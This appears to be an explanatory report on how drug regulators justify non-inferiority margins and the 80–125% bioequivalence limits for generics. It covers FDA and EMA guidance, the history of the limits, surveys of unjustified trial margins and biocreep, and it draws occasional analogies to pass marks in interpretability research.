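The FDA describes setting M2 at half of M1 as "usual practice" for trials that count heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. One reason is that these drugs may have small effects, and losing most of that benefit would be clinically unacceptable. The other is that a stricter M2, which the FDA acknowledges might be clinically reasonable, would usually require too many patients.

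If the two drugs are equally good, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Requiring the new drug to keep 60% of the existing drug's effect instead of 50% shrinks the margin by a fifth and increases the trial size by 56%. Requiring 75% halves the margin and makes the trial four times as large. When the existing drug has a large effect, a stricter requirement is feasible, and the FDA may then ask the new drug to keep more than half of that effect.

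For antibiotics, which have large effects, regulators usually use a fixed margin of 10 to 15 percentage points instead. There are no placebo-controlled trials from which to calculate M1 for pneumonia caught outside hospital. In observational studies from the 1920s to the 1960s, between 31% and 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those on antibacterial drugs. These data are poor by modern standards, and the 82% figure comes from only 17 patients. But the smallest difference between treated and untreated groups was 18 points, so the FDA is confident that a margin of about 10 points is well below the drugs' whole effect.

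That 10-point margin, like the 1.05-point margin for the heart attack drug reteplase, applies to deaths. It would allow up to 100 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with about 10 for reteplase. The FDA calls the larger margin clinically appropriate but does not reconcile it with the smaller one. The tenfold difference probably reflects the size of the existing drugs' effects more than any view of how many deaths are tolerable. Drug companies complained that the 2010 draft's definition of M2 was vague and subjective, and Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version did not provide a new definition.

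The FDA may accept a wider M2 if the outcome is reversible, or if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. It may also accept a near miss on M2. For example, if a trial had to rule out a loss of more than 50% but ruled out only losses above 52%, the FDA may still accept the result because nothing suggests that the drug is useless. It would rarely accept a near miss on M1, which is like failing to beat a placebo.

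In practice, the flexibility can exceed two percentage points. Two trials compared Xeloda, a cancer drug in tablet form, with the standard treatment for advanced bowel cancer. Xeloda had to keep at least half of that treatment's effect on survival. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39% of that effect, but the other could rule out only a loss of more than 90%. The FDA says it relaxed the criterion because there were two trials. It also considered that tumours responded more often to Xeloda and that the drug is chemically very similar to part of the standard treatment.

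Treating M2 as flexible and M1 as strict would also make sense in interpretability. If a use calls for 90% recovery and a circuit reaches 89%, a researcher could reasonably accept it and explain why, but no explanation would justify accepting a circuit that can't be told apart from a random one.

### The European draft guideline

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is stricter than the FDA about what can justify a margin. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) was open for consultation from November 2025 to 31 May 2026. The EMA still listed it as a draft in August 2026, and there is no sign of an adopted version since. It would replace a 2005 guideline, in which the EMA required clinical and statistical grounds for every margin but said that no rule could cover all clinical situations.

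The draft ties the type of justification to the purpose of the trial. If a company wants to show only that its drug is better than no treatment, which the EMA calls absolute efficacy, the justification is mainly statistical. The margin has to be small enough to make the indirect comparison with placebo reliable. If the company wants to show that its drug is not unacceptably worse than the existing one, or relative efficacy, it needs a clinical argument about how large a loss patients can bear. Claims about safety need a clinical argument too, in this case about how much extra risk is acceptable. So do claims that two drugs are equivalent, for which the result has to fall between a lower and an upper limit. (Limits for the blood levels of generic drugs are outside the draft's scope.)

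The EMA gives a worked example on a scale where higher scores are better. In past trials, the existing drug beat placebo by 13 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. The largest possible margin is therefore 10 points. To guard against failures of constancy, the company decides to keep at least 60% of the benefit, so the margin is (1 − 0.6) × 10, or 4 points. In the new trial, the new drug scores 5 points better than the existing one, with an interval from −1 to 11. At worst, it is about 1 point worse, which is within the 4-point margin, so it passes.

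The drug also passes under the synthesis method, which adds 40% of the old effect to the new result. This gives 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2, with an interval from 4.1 to 16.3. The whole interval is above zero, so the drug has kept at least 60% of the benefit. With the same standard errors, the new drug would pass the fixed-margin test if its estimated advantage were above 2.0 points, and the synthesis test if it were above 0.9. An estimate of 1.5 would therefore pass only the synthesis test.

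In this example, the 60% supports the conclusion that the new drug beats placebo, but it doesn't show that a loss of 4 points is acceptable for patients. The EMA insists that a retained fraction is not in itself a clinical justification, because someone still has to judge what losing the rest would mean for patients. If the existing drug's effect were 50 points instead of 10, keeping 60% would permit a loss of 20, and the percentage alone would not make that loss acceptable. Likewise, preserving half of streptokinase's benefit doesn't clinically justify the reteplase margin. That would take an argument for accepting up to 10 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

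The EMA suggests several sources for a clinical argument. A company can look at which differences earlier trials in the same field treated as important and which they dismissed as irrelevant. It can also consult specialists and patient representatives, and relate the margin to outcomes that patients care about. The EMA also says that an irrelevant loss should be smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, roughly the smallest change that matters to patients, and that the margin should be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective.

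The EMA and the FDA seem to disagree about whether to widen the margin for a drug with some other advantage, such as fewer side effects. The FDA allows a wider M2 for such a drug. The EMA agrees that the advantage can make up for a modest loss of efficacy when regulators weigh the final results, but it does not let a company widen the margin in advance for a benefit the company only expects. The company should test for that benefit in the same trial. The EMA's rule seems better for interpretability, where researchers often defend a rough explanation as simple enough to be useful. Usefulness can also be measured, and until someone measures it, it is a weak reason for lowering the pass mark.

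The FDA and the EMA also disagree about whether the margin should depend on what trial is feasible. The FDA accepts that the cost of larger trials has helped to keep M2 at half of M1. The EMA objects to choosing "an arbitrary achievable margin" when no trial of a practical size could meet a sound one. It says the company should instead acknowledge that it can't demonstrate efficacy to the expected standard. The EMA's position is easier to defend, because the number of patients a company can recruit doesn't affect how much harm a worse drug does. Its drawback is that some useful drugs will go without proof of relative efficacy. An interpretability team faces the same choice if its best circuit recovers 70% and the intended use needs 95%. Under the EMA's rule, the team would keep the mark at 95% and report that the circuit failed.

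## How the 80–125% bioequivalence limits were set

For most generic drugs, regulators use one conventional number, whereas they derive non-inferiority margins from past trials. A company that wants to sell a generic has to show that its tablets are bioequivalent to the brand-name product, meaning that they release the same drug into the blood about as fast and in about the same amount. It usually doesn't have to show that the tablets are effective in treating patients.

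In a standard study, healthy volunteers take the generic and the brand-name drug on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers measure the drug's peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration over time. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the brand's and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio. The generic passes if both intervals lie entirely between 80% and 125%. By March 2026 the FDA had published guidance for 2,407 individual products, and 61% of these documents recommended blood studies.

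The 80% and 125% limits come from non-binding FDA guidance, not from US law. The law requires only that the rate and extent of absorption show no "significant difference", according to the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026). In a footnote to its draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the agency bases the limits on "a clinical judgment" that products outside the range should not reach the market. The agency issued the final version in May 2026, and its notice does not list new limits among the changes.

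### Where 20% and 125% came from

Regulators became interested in blood levels after some generics turned out not to work. In 1967 researchers found no trace of the antibiotic chloramphenicol in the blood of some patients who had taken generic versions. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* (2017) reports that some manufacturers had used a coating that kept the drug from dissolving. Between 1967 and 1975 the FDA asked five outside committees how to judge whether a generic was equivalent.

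The Vienna consultancy BEBAC quotes the recollections of Jerome Skelly, who worked at the FDA in 1971. That year the agency investigated a maker of digoxin, a heart drug, that mixed its ingredients by rolling a drum across the floor. The tablets' digoxin content ranged from 10% to 156%. The FDA then began requiring a generic's average total exposure to be within 20% of the brand's. At first, staff measured exposure by plotting blood levels on paper, cutting out the area under the curve and weighing it.

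The 20% margin behind the 80–125% rule does not seem to have come from a study. Bonate (1998), in *Bioequivalence question*, asked a mailing list for the rule's scientific basis. Lewis Sheiner replied that the range was originally 80–120% and came from the idea that a 20% deviation is generally unimportant biologically. Chuanpu Hu of the FDA quoted the agency's 1992 guidance, which explains only why the upper limit is 125% rather than 120%.

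That explanation is mathematical. If a generic delivers 80% of the brand's exposure, then the brand delivers 1/0.80, or 125%, of the generic's. The two limits describe the same gap seen from either side, and on a logarithmic scale they are equally far from a perfect match at zero:

$$\ln 0.80 = -0.223 \qquad \ln 1.00 = 0 \qquad \ln 1.25 = +0.223$$

Statisticians analyse blood levels as logarithms because the raw values are skewed. On that scale, the middle of an 80–120% range is about 98%, so a generic that delivered slightly less drug than the brand would be more likely to pass than one that matched it exactly.

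Other ranges would also have fixed this problem. BEBAC describes one group that wanted to keep the range 40 points wide, which works out at about 82–122%. Another wanted to keep the upper limit at 120%, which implies a lower limit of about 83%. Supporters of 80–125% argued that the 80% limit had served well and that these were "nice numbers". The upper limit therefore rose from 120% to 125% without new evidence that patients could safely absorb more of a drug.

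### Testing a product against the limits

In a small study, an average can fall within 20% by chance, so the FDA also needed a way to account for this. Its first two attempts had serious flaws.

The 75/75 rule was proposed in 1978 for tricyclic antidepressants. As quoted in Schütz (2019), *History lessons*, it required at least 75% of volunteers to absorb more than 75% as much drug from the generic as from the brand. A later form required at least 75% of the individual generic-to-brand ratios to lie between 75% and 125%. BEBAC applies this form to a study of 12 volunteers. Nine had ratios within the range, so the generic passes, even though the other three had ratios of 154%, 174% and 177%. The rule didn't account for how extreme those three were or for the size of the study. Critics quickly pointed out that a highly variable product could pass by luck.

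The other was the power approach. Researchers first tested whether the two products differed. If the difference was statistically significant, the generic failed. If it was not, the generic passed only if the study had an estimated chance of at least 80% of detecting a 20% difference.

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that the power approach could fail a generic because its study was more precise. Suppose the limits are 20 units in either direction and a small study finds a difference of 10 units. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the generic passes. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant and the generic fails, although the second study gives much stronger evidence that the true difference is below 20. The power approach could also be too lenient. In a somewhat larger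 study, a product exactly at the limit could have a 9.6% chance of passing, and with very large samples the worst-case chance approached 20%.

Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, favoured two one-sided tests. As in a non-inferiority trial, the company has to provide evidence that the difference is not too large, but in both directions. For example, *Pharmacokinetics and bioequivalence of two formulations of mifepristone tablets* (2024), a study of 40 volunteers, found that the peak concentration on the test tablets was 98.76% of the peak on the reference tablets.

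1. Take the logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.0125. The limits are −0.223 and +0.223.
2. Find the standard error of this figure. From the published interval, it works out at 0.0725.
3. Test against the lower limit. The result is (−0.0125 + 0.223) / 0.0725 = 2.9 standard errors above it.
4. Test against the upper limit. The result is (0.223 + 0.0125) / 0.0725 = 3.2 standard errors below it.
5. Compare both figures with 1.69, the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test in a study of this size. Both are larger, so the tablets pass on peak concentration.

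The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. It extends 1.69 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from 87.40% to 111.61%, which is inside the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate. The true ratio can't be both below 80% and above 125%, so an unacceptable product still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

This procedure reverses both verdicts that Schuirmann criticised. With a standard error of 2, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 units and the generic passes. With a standard error of 6, it runs from about −1 to 21 and the generic fails.

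The table shows how the 12 volunteers in BEBAC's example fare under each rule:

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 75/75 rule | Pass | 9 of 12 ratios are within 75–125% |
| Power approach | Fail | Estimated power is 46.4%, below the required 80% |
| 90% interval within 80–120% | Fail | The interval is 87.40–121.73% |
| 90% interval within 80–125% | Pass | The interval is 87.40–121.73% |

The last two rows differ only because of the change made for symmetry. Schuirmann's method controls the risk of error once somebody has chosen the limits, but it can't show that the limits are right. He said that choice should be made by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!"

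### Tighter limits for risk and wider limits for noise

A 20% difference can be harmful with narrow therapeutic index drugs, such as warfarin or the epilepsy drug phenytoin, because a small change in blood level can make the treatment fail or poison the patient. *Critical Remarks on Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence* (Schütz, Labes and Wolfsegger, 2022) reports that the EMA halves the permitted difference to 10% for these drugs, which gives limits of 90.00–111.11%.

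The FDA instead ties the limits to how much blood levels vary when the same person takes the brand-name product more than once, with tighter limits when they vary less. In its 2022 draft, the FDA also requires that these generics pass the ordinary 80–125% test and that their blood levels vary within a person less than 2.5 times as much as the brand's.

Highly variable drugs have the opposite problem. The FDA defines them as drugs whose blood measurements vary by 30% or more within the same person. This variation widens the confidence interval, even if the products are identical. If the standard error in the mifepristone study had been twice as large, the tablets would have failed even with a ratio of exactly 100%, because the interval would have run from 78% to 128%.

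A company can solve this by recruiting more volunteers, but regulators also allow wider limits. With $s$ for the within-person standard deviation on the log scale, the FDA switches to a scaled test when $s$ reaches 0.294. Its constants imply these limits:

$$\exp\left(\pm\frac{\ln 1.25}{0.25}\,s\right) = \exp(\pm 0.893\,s)$$

Regulators differ in how far they let the limits widen:

| Regulator | Limits for highly variable drugs |
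|---|---|
| EMA | Widen gradually from 80–125% to at most 69.84–143.19% |
| Health Canada | Widen gradually from 80–125% to at most 66.7–150.0% |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | 75.00–133.33% once variability exceeds 30% |
| FDA | About 77–130% at the switch and 66–152% at 50% variability, with no cap |

The EMA and the Gulf states mainly apply the wider limits to peak concentration, and Health Canada applies them to total exposure. All four still require the observed ratio itself to be within 80–125%.

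Wider limits for highly variable drugs are harder to defend than narrower limits for risky ones, which have a clinical rationale. Some highly variable drugs may be safe over a wide range of blood levels, but variability alone does not prove it. The scaled methods also set the limits using variability estimated from the same study, so if the study overestimates variability by chance, the company gets an easier test.

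Schütz and colleagues simulated a million studies for each of many combinations of method, variability and sample size. For a drug with a true variability of 30%, a product exactly at the limit should pass no more than 5% of the time. In studies of 48 volunteers, it passed 8% of the time under the EMA's method, 17% under the FDA's and 23% under the Gulf states'. FDA staff have proposed judging their method against a different limit, which lowers its worst case in these simulations to between 6% and 7%. Schütz and colleagues would prefer regulators to pool past data on each drug and publish fixed, wider limits where these are justified. Similarly, if researchers lowered the pass mark for faithfulness whenever a circuit's score varied a lot between prompts, they would reward noisy tests.

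### Whether the track record justifies the limits

Schütz and colleagues call the 20% figure "arbitrary (as any other)", but think decades of use have shown that it is good enough. Apart from case reports about narrow therapeutic index drugs, they see no sign that switching between brands and generics has made treatment less safe or less effective. Generics are widely used in the US, where they filled 70% of 3.4 billion prescriptions, according to Carpenter and Tobbell's *Bioequivalence* (2011).

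The evidence for this defence is less direct than it sounds. Schütz and colleagues cite a 2009 review of 12 years of FDA bioequivalence data. Such data can show how closely drug levels in the blood match between generics and brands, but not how patients fared. BEBAC describes a more direct test from the early 1980s, when brand-name companies tried to discredit the approach by comparing blood studies with large trials in patients. Each product either passed both or failed both. The companies had a strong incentive to find a counterexample, so their failure to find one is fairly persuasive, although BEBAC gives no figures.

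The rest of the case is that nobody has noticed widespread harm. This is stronger evidence if the harm would be easy to notice. A doctor may well connect a seizure with a recent change of tablets in a patient whose epilepsy had been under control, but slightly worse blood pressure across thousands of patients would be much easier to miss.

Few approved generics are likely to differ from the brand by as much as 20%, so even a perfect safety record would not show that a difference of that size is harmless. The whole confidence interval has to fit within the limits, so the observed ratio usually has to be much closer to 100%. At the precision of the mifepristone study, it would have to be between about 90% and 111%. The safety record is therefore better evidence for the whole procedure, including the confidence interval requirement and the manufacturing controls, than for the 20% figure.

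The record does not show that 80–125% is the best range either. Schütz and colleagues note that European regulators approved many products under looser limits, and that South Africa uses 75.00–133.33% for peak concentration. Limits that are too strict are also harder to detect than limits that are far too loose. Loose limits would eventually harm patients and somebody might notice, but products rejected under strict limits never reach patients, so nobody learns that they would have been fine.

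Still, the limits are better justified now than when the FDA first adopted the 20% figure. Regulators have used roughly the same measurements and limits for decades, and they can check them against patients' health as well as blood tests. They have also set stricter limits for the drugs that prompted the case reports. Companies must send the FDA both their failed and successful studies of a generic, so the agency doesn't see only the good results.

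People can therefore choose a number by convention and justify it later, if they apply it consistently and track what happens to the products that pass. The 70% mark for circuits has not yet been justified this way. Researchers calculate the score with different formulas, and there appears to be no systematic evidence on how circuits that passed performed in use.

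## How often non-inferiority margins are unjustified or criticised as arbitrary

Regulators have published methods for deriving a margin, but many researchers do not appear to use them. Nearly every published non-inferiority trial states its margin, but only about half give any reason for it, and far fewer give a reason that a reader could check. Critics have often attacked these margins as arbitrary, though nobody seems to have counted how often.

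### Trials that give no reason

*Non-inferiority trials* (Rehal, Morris and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 168 articles published in leading medical journals between January 2010 and May 2015. Of these, 98% stated a margin and 45% made some attempt, however poor, to justify it.

Researchers may justify a margin in the trial's protocol rather than in the published article. *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes protocols alongside its articles, and when Rehal and colleagues read both, the share of the 61 articles from that journal with a justification rose from 31% to 64%. Surveys that rely on articles alone therefore overstate how many margins lack a justification, although more than a third of these trials still gave none.

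Most other surveys give similar figures for different kinds of trial. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* (Wangge, Klungel and colleagues, 2010) took a random sample of drug trials from PubMed. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* (Althunian, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) looked only at double-blind drug trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which drug. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) covered the five general medical journals with the highest impact. *Non-Inferiority Trials* (Sengul, Escobar and colleagues, 2024) included journals of every kind and found that the share of trials that gave a reason for their margin rose from 37% in 2014 to 57% in 2019, or 49% for both years together.

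*A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) searched registers, protocols and funding documents as well as articles. It found a justification for the margin in 54% of 114 trials and none in 21%. The other 25% had too little documentation to tell, often because the trial was still running. Excluding these unclear cases, 72% of trials had a justification.

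Two surveys of single diseases fall well outside this range. *Methodological standards in non-inferiority AIDS trials* (Parienti, Verdon and Massari, 2006) found a justification for the margin in only 4 of 18 large HIV trials. *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* reports a rationale for 88% of 285 cancer trials, but its standard was fairly lenient, since it left out trials that had not set a margin in advance and counted feasibility as a rationale.

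| Survey | Sample | Trials that give a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parienti and colleagues | 18 large HIV trials | 22% |
| Wangge and colleagues | 232 drug trials, up to February 2009 | 46% |
| Rehal and colleagues | 168 articles in leading journals, 2010–2015 | 45% |
| Althunian and colleagues | 273 double-blind drug trials, up to February 2015 | 42% |
| Aberegg and colleagues | 163 trials in five leading journals, 2011–2016 | 42% |
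| Sengul and colleagues | 823 trials in all kinds of journals, 2014 and 2019 | 49% |
| Totton and colleagues | 114 UK publicly funded trials | 54%, with 25% unclear |
| *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* | 285 cancer trials, 2000–2019 | 88% |

Some of these samples overlap. Rehal and colleagues and Aberegg and colleagues, for example, reviewed many of the same journals for the same years, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their samples were separate.

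Few researchers publicly register their margin before the trial. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) examined 266 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2010 and 2015. Only 8 gave a margin when they registered, and another 20 first gave one after data collection had ended. Of the 208 later published in journals as non-inferiority trials, 41% justified the margin. Registration has improved only slightly. Of 327 trials registered between January 2022 and June 2023, 30 gave a margin and 6 justified it.

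It is unclear how often researchers change their margins after a trial starts. Reinaud and colleagues found only five trials that gave a margin in both the register and the article, and the two margins matched in all five. They also cite Dekkers and colleagues, who found that 9% of margins differed between the protocols sent to ethics committees and the published articles.

### Reasons that are hard to check

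Aberegg and colleagues come closest to separating weak reasons for a margin from good ones. In their sample, 58% of trials gave no reason, 17% gave a vague one, and 25% gave one specific enough for someone else to reproduce the margin. A reason can be reproducible and still be poor. For example, others can reproduce a margin copied from an earlier trial, but copying it doesn't show that it was right.

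Vague reasons for a margin are often little more than an assurance. Rehal and colleagues found some margins that researchers had simply "deemed appropriate" and others that rested on a consensus of unnamed experts. They point out that agreement among 3 doctors at one hospital means much less than agreement among 20 from several hospitals. Of the 168 articles they reviewed, 32 appealed to clinical judgement without consulting outside experts or citing past trials of the existing drug. Only 13 based the margin on keeping part of that drug's measured effect.

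The FDA's fixed-margin method, which starts from the low end of the existing drug's estimated effect, is even rarer. Althunian and colleagues found that only 13 of 273 margins (5%) used it. Another 34 used the best estimate of the existing drug's effect, and 42 relied on expert opinion. Five were based on the new drug's results in earlier trials, which can't show how much of the existing drug's benefit patients could acceptably lose.

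Guidelines generally call for justifying a margin on both statistical and clinical grounds, but only 6 of the 62 justifications that Totton and colleagues found used both. Most of the 62 were purely clinical, so they did not show that the margin was smaller than M1. Sengul and colleagues found that only 3% of trials in 2014 and 5% in 2019 stated how much of the existing treatment's effect the margin would preserve.

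The high figure for cancer trials looks less impressive on this test. In 39% of the trials, the rationale came from past survival rates. These show how long patients on the standard treatment live, but not how much longer they live because of it, so they can't be used to estimate M1. About a third of the trials used the measured effect of the standard treatment, and 9% said the margin was statistically appropriate or feasible.

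### How widely margins vary

Cancer trials often express the margin as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events such as deaths or relapses occur in two groups. Across 192 trials in the oncology review, margins ranged from 1.05 to 2.05, with a median of 1.29. The strictest margin allowed a 5% higher rate of events on the new treatment, and the loosest allowed slightly more than double the rate. In trials that measured overall survival, margins ranged from 1.05 to 1.82.

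Margins can vary without being arbitrary. A larger loss may be acceptable if the new treatment spares patients severe side effects, or if the outcome is a treatable relapse rather than death. But the 21 trials that gave no rationale had a median margin of 1.34, compared with 1.26 for the rest. With so few trials, this is weak evidence that researchers who don't explain their margins choose more lenient ones.

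Margins for outcomes that include death vary even more. Aberegg and colleagues found 48 such comparisons, with margins from 0.4 to 19.1 percentage points and an average of 6.1. A margin of 19.1 points does not necessarily allow 19 extra deaths per 100 patients, because trials often combine death with other events, such as hospital admission. *Use of Mortality as an Endpoint in Noninferiority Trials* (Hersh, Walter and Aberegg, 2019) identified 67 trials that used mortality, and 56 of them combined it with other events.

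Readers can also misunderstand the scale of a margin. Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, interpret a 19% margin as a share of the standard treatment's benefit. They calculate that if the treatment saved 10 patients in 100, the margin would allow just under 1.9 extra deaths per 100 patients. But Aberegg and colleagues measured their 19.1% as a difference in absolute risk, which would allow about 19 extra events per 100 patients.

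Some large margins do apply to death alone. *Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials*, a simulation study of trials for new antibacterial drugs, uses margins of 15 and 20 percentage points for death within 28 days. The 20-point margin, which comes from an earlier trial, would allow a death rate of up to 61% on the new treatment, given an assumed rate of 41% on the existing one. A trial with that margin would need only 60 patients per group, compared with 93 for the 15-point margin.

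### The FDA's step function for antibiotics

The FDA once gave companies standard margins for antibiotics, which made their trials more consistent but did not solve the problem of justification. In the FDA's *Clinical Development and Labeling of Anti-Infective Drug Products*, a set of recommendations from 1992, the agency said that changing interpretations of trial data had confused both companies and its own reviewers. It set the margin according to the success rate of whichever drug did better in the trial:

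| Success rate of the better drug | Margin |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | 10 percentage points |
| 80–89% | 15 percentage points |
| 70–79% | 20 percentage points |

Most companies that compared antibiotics for FDA approval in the 1990s used these steps. The agency said it did not want a "cookbook" approach, but the table let companies look up a margin without justifying it.

The steps meant that a small difference in the old drug's cure rate could decide whether a new drug passed. Suppose the confidence interval shows that a new antibiotic could be up to 12 points worse than the old one. The new drug would fail if the old one cured 91% of patients, but pass if it cured 89%. The margin also depended on the trial's own results, so an unusually low cure rate, whether from bad luck or careless work, could make the test easier to pass. This raised the chance of accepting an inferior drug above the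 test's intended limit.

More basically, the table ignored how many patients would have recovered without treatment. If 75% of patients recover on an antibiotic and 65% on a placebo, the antibiotic's effect (M1) is 10 points. The table would set the margin at 20 points, so a drug with no effect could easily pass. This was a realistic concern for milder infections. In 2010 the FDA thought it unlikely that past data would support any margin for bacterial sinusitis, middle ear infections or flare-ups of chronic bronchitis.

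The FDA dropped the steps in February 2001, after international guidelines had tied the choice of margin to evidence of the existing drug's effect. A year later, its advisers agreed that infections differ too much for a single statistical requirement. In its *Guidance for Industry* on antibacterial trials, the FDA instead asks companies to justify the margin with evidence for each infection they study. It considers the evidence good enough to set a margin for some serious infections, including several kinds of bacterial pneumonia and acute skin infections.

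### Objections to M2 and the 50% rule

Companies had already complained that M2 was subjective. The European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry argued that it was unnecessary. In *Comments on Draft FDA “Guidance for Industry”*, a response to the 2010 draft, the federation proposed that ruling out M1 should be enough for approval, because it shows that the new drug works.

The federation's best argument is that whether a drug must preserve an existing benefit should depend on whether an effective treatment exists, not on which kind of trial the company runs. Suppose an existing drug cures 10 percentage points more patients than a placebo does, and a new drug cures 4 points more than the placebo. The new drug could win approval by beating a placebo, but it should fail a non-inferiority trial that requires it to keep half of the existing drug's effect.

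This is a real inconsistency, but dropping M2 is only one way to remove it. Regulators could instead compare new drugs with existing ones even when the company's trial used a placebo. M2 also gives some protection if the existing drug works less well than it used to. The federation accepts that regulators may need to allow for this, but would do so by reducing M1. The EMA's 2025 draft partly answers the objection because it requires a clinical argument about acceptable loss only when a company claims more than an advantage over no treatment.

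The federation also warns that companies will arrive at different M2s because they consult different advisers. That is probably true, but using M1 alone also involves a judgement about acceptable loss. It would allow patients to lose almost all of the existing drug's benefit, which needs a defence too.

The usual rule of preserving half of the existing drug's effect can also be criticised as arbitrary, since nothing about a disease makes 50% the right fraction. European regulators suggested margins of a half or a third of that effect in a 1999 concept paper, but decided in 2005 that such a fraction was not an acceptable justification. Althunian and colleagues found trials designed to preserve anything from 0% to 85% of the effect. The best defence of the 50% rule is that it helps keep useless drugs off the market.

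### Whether wide margins make success too easy

Matson argues in *Incentives and Noninferiority Designs* that researchers increasingly choose margins so wide that success is almost inevitable. One of his examples is EVERDAC, which tested whether doctors treating patients in shock can delay inserting an arterial catheter, which monitors blood pressure. The margin allowed the death rate to be 5 percentage points higher with the delay. A monitoring device is unlikely to change the death rate by anywhere near that much, so the trial would probably have passed whether or not delaying the catheter was a good idea. He blames academic incentives, because a large trial with a positive result is more likely to get into a leading journal.

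Rehal and colleagues and Aberegg and colleagues both put the success rate of non-inferiority trials at 79%. Rehal and colleagues note that more than 70% of published superiority trials also succeed, so journals' preference for positive results may partly explain the high rate. In the oncology review, 61% of trials succeeded, 30% failed, and the rest had not yet reported results.

Articles that did not justify their margins were not clearly more likely to claim non-inferiority either. Rehal and colleagues graded articles on whether they justified the margin, analysed the results in more than one way and used consistent error rates. Of the articles that did none of these, 62% claimed non-inferiority, compared with 79% of the whole sample.

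Matson's criticism is more convincing when it concerns the outcome as well as the margin. If a treatment can barely affect the outcome, meeting even a fairly strict margin shows little. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, the protocol for a Swedish trial of cutting unnecessary tests in intensive care, sets a 3-point margin for deaths. The researchers consider a true effect of nearly that size implausible, but admit that a margin of 1 or 2 points would require a trial several times larger. They also measure other safety outcomes that should worsen before deaths increase. Those outcomes justify the trial better than the margin alone could, although feasibility still influenced the choice of margin.

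The usual way of classifying results can also favour a new treatment. One trial compared antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis, using a margin of 24 percentage points. Treatment failed 27 points more often with antibiotics, with a confidence interval from 21 to 33. Because part of the interval was below 24, the reporting guidelines class this result as inconclusive, not as evidence that antibiotics are inferior. Aberegg and colleagues found that in 18 of 182 comparisons, the new treatment was significantly worse but was classed as inconclusive or non-inferior.

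### Biocreep

A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may become the standard for testing the next one. Effectiveness could therefore decline over several trials, which is called biocreep. Suppose drug A cures 10 percentage points more patients than a placebo, and every trial uses a 5-point margin. Drug B could pass while being 5 points worse than A, and drug C could pass while being 5 points worse than B. C would then be no better than a placebo.

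This exact sequence is unlikely. With the usual 95% interval, a drug whose true loss equals the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing, so two such drugs in a row would pass about once in 1,600 attempts. Drugs with smaller losses pass much more easily, which makes a slow decline over many generations more plausible than a sudden one. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins partly on the existing drug's placebo-controlled trials, not only on its results against an earlier drug.

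The available evidence does not show a general decline. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* reports that new treatments did slightly better on average than old ones across 63 registered trials. In the 151 comparisons that Aberegg and colleagues could put on a common scale, the average difference was only 0.04 percentage points. *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials*, a review of cancer drugs, reports a pooled hazard ratio for death of 0.97 (interval 0.92 to 1.02). These averages all include treatments that failed their trials, so those that passed probably did somewhat better.

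In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) simulated 174 real trials 10,000 times each, using the trials' actual margins and sample sizes. They had to assume how good the new treatments really were, and in their main scenario 69% were at least slightly worse than the old ones. Among the treatments that passed, an average of 52% were still worse, so the trials filtered out some inferior treatments but let many through.

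The result depends heavily on that 69%. When Gladstone and Vach assumed that half of new treatments were worse, the share of worse treatments among those that passed fell to 36%. The results from registered trials fit this assumption better, since they show a small average advantage for new treatments. "Worse" also includes losses too small to matter, which non-inferiority trials deliberately allow.

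None of these studies follows successive generations of drugs, so they can't rule out biocreep in a particular field. The risk of biocreep may be greater for heart devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, describes stents and heart valves that manufacturers tested against competing devices, often with margins that allowed more than 1.5 times the risk. Many of these devices had no clear advantage to make up for a loss of efficacy. The review also warns against relying on untested advantages. Dissolving stents were supposed to need a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs and cause fewer late clots. They passed several trials that measured early complications, but the expected advantages did not appear, and the stents did worse than ordinary ones in some respects.

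### Margins that allow extra deaths

Some critics object to any margin that allows extra deaths. Willems and colleagues describe a *Lancet* article in which Garattini and Bertele called non-inferiority trials always unethical, because they expose patients to possible harm without offering a better main outcome. *Are noninferiority studies ethically inferior?* (2018) adds that such trials may lack equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. In 2005, European regulators said it was very difficult to justify a margin of any size for a treatment that prevents death when patients have no second chance at treatment.

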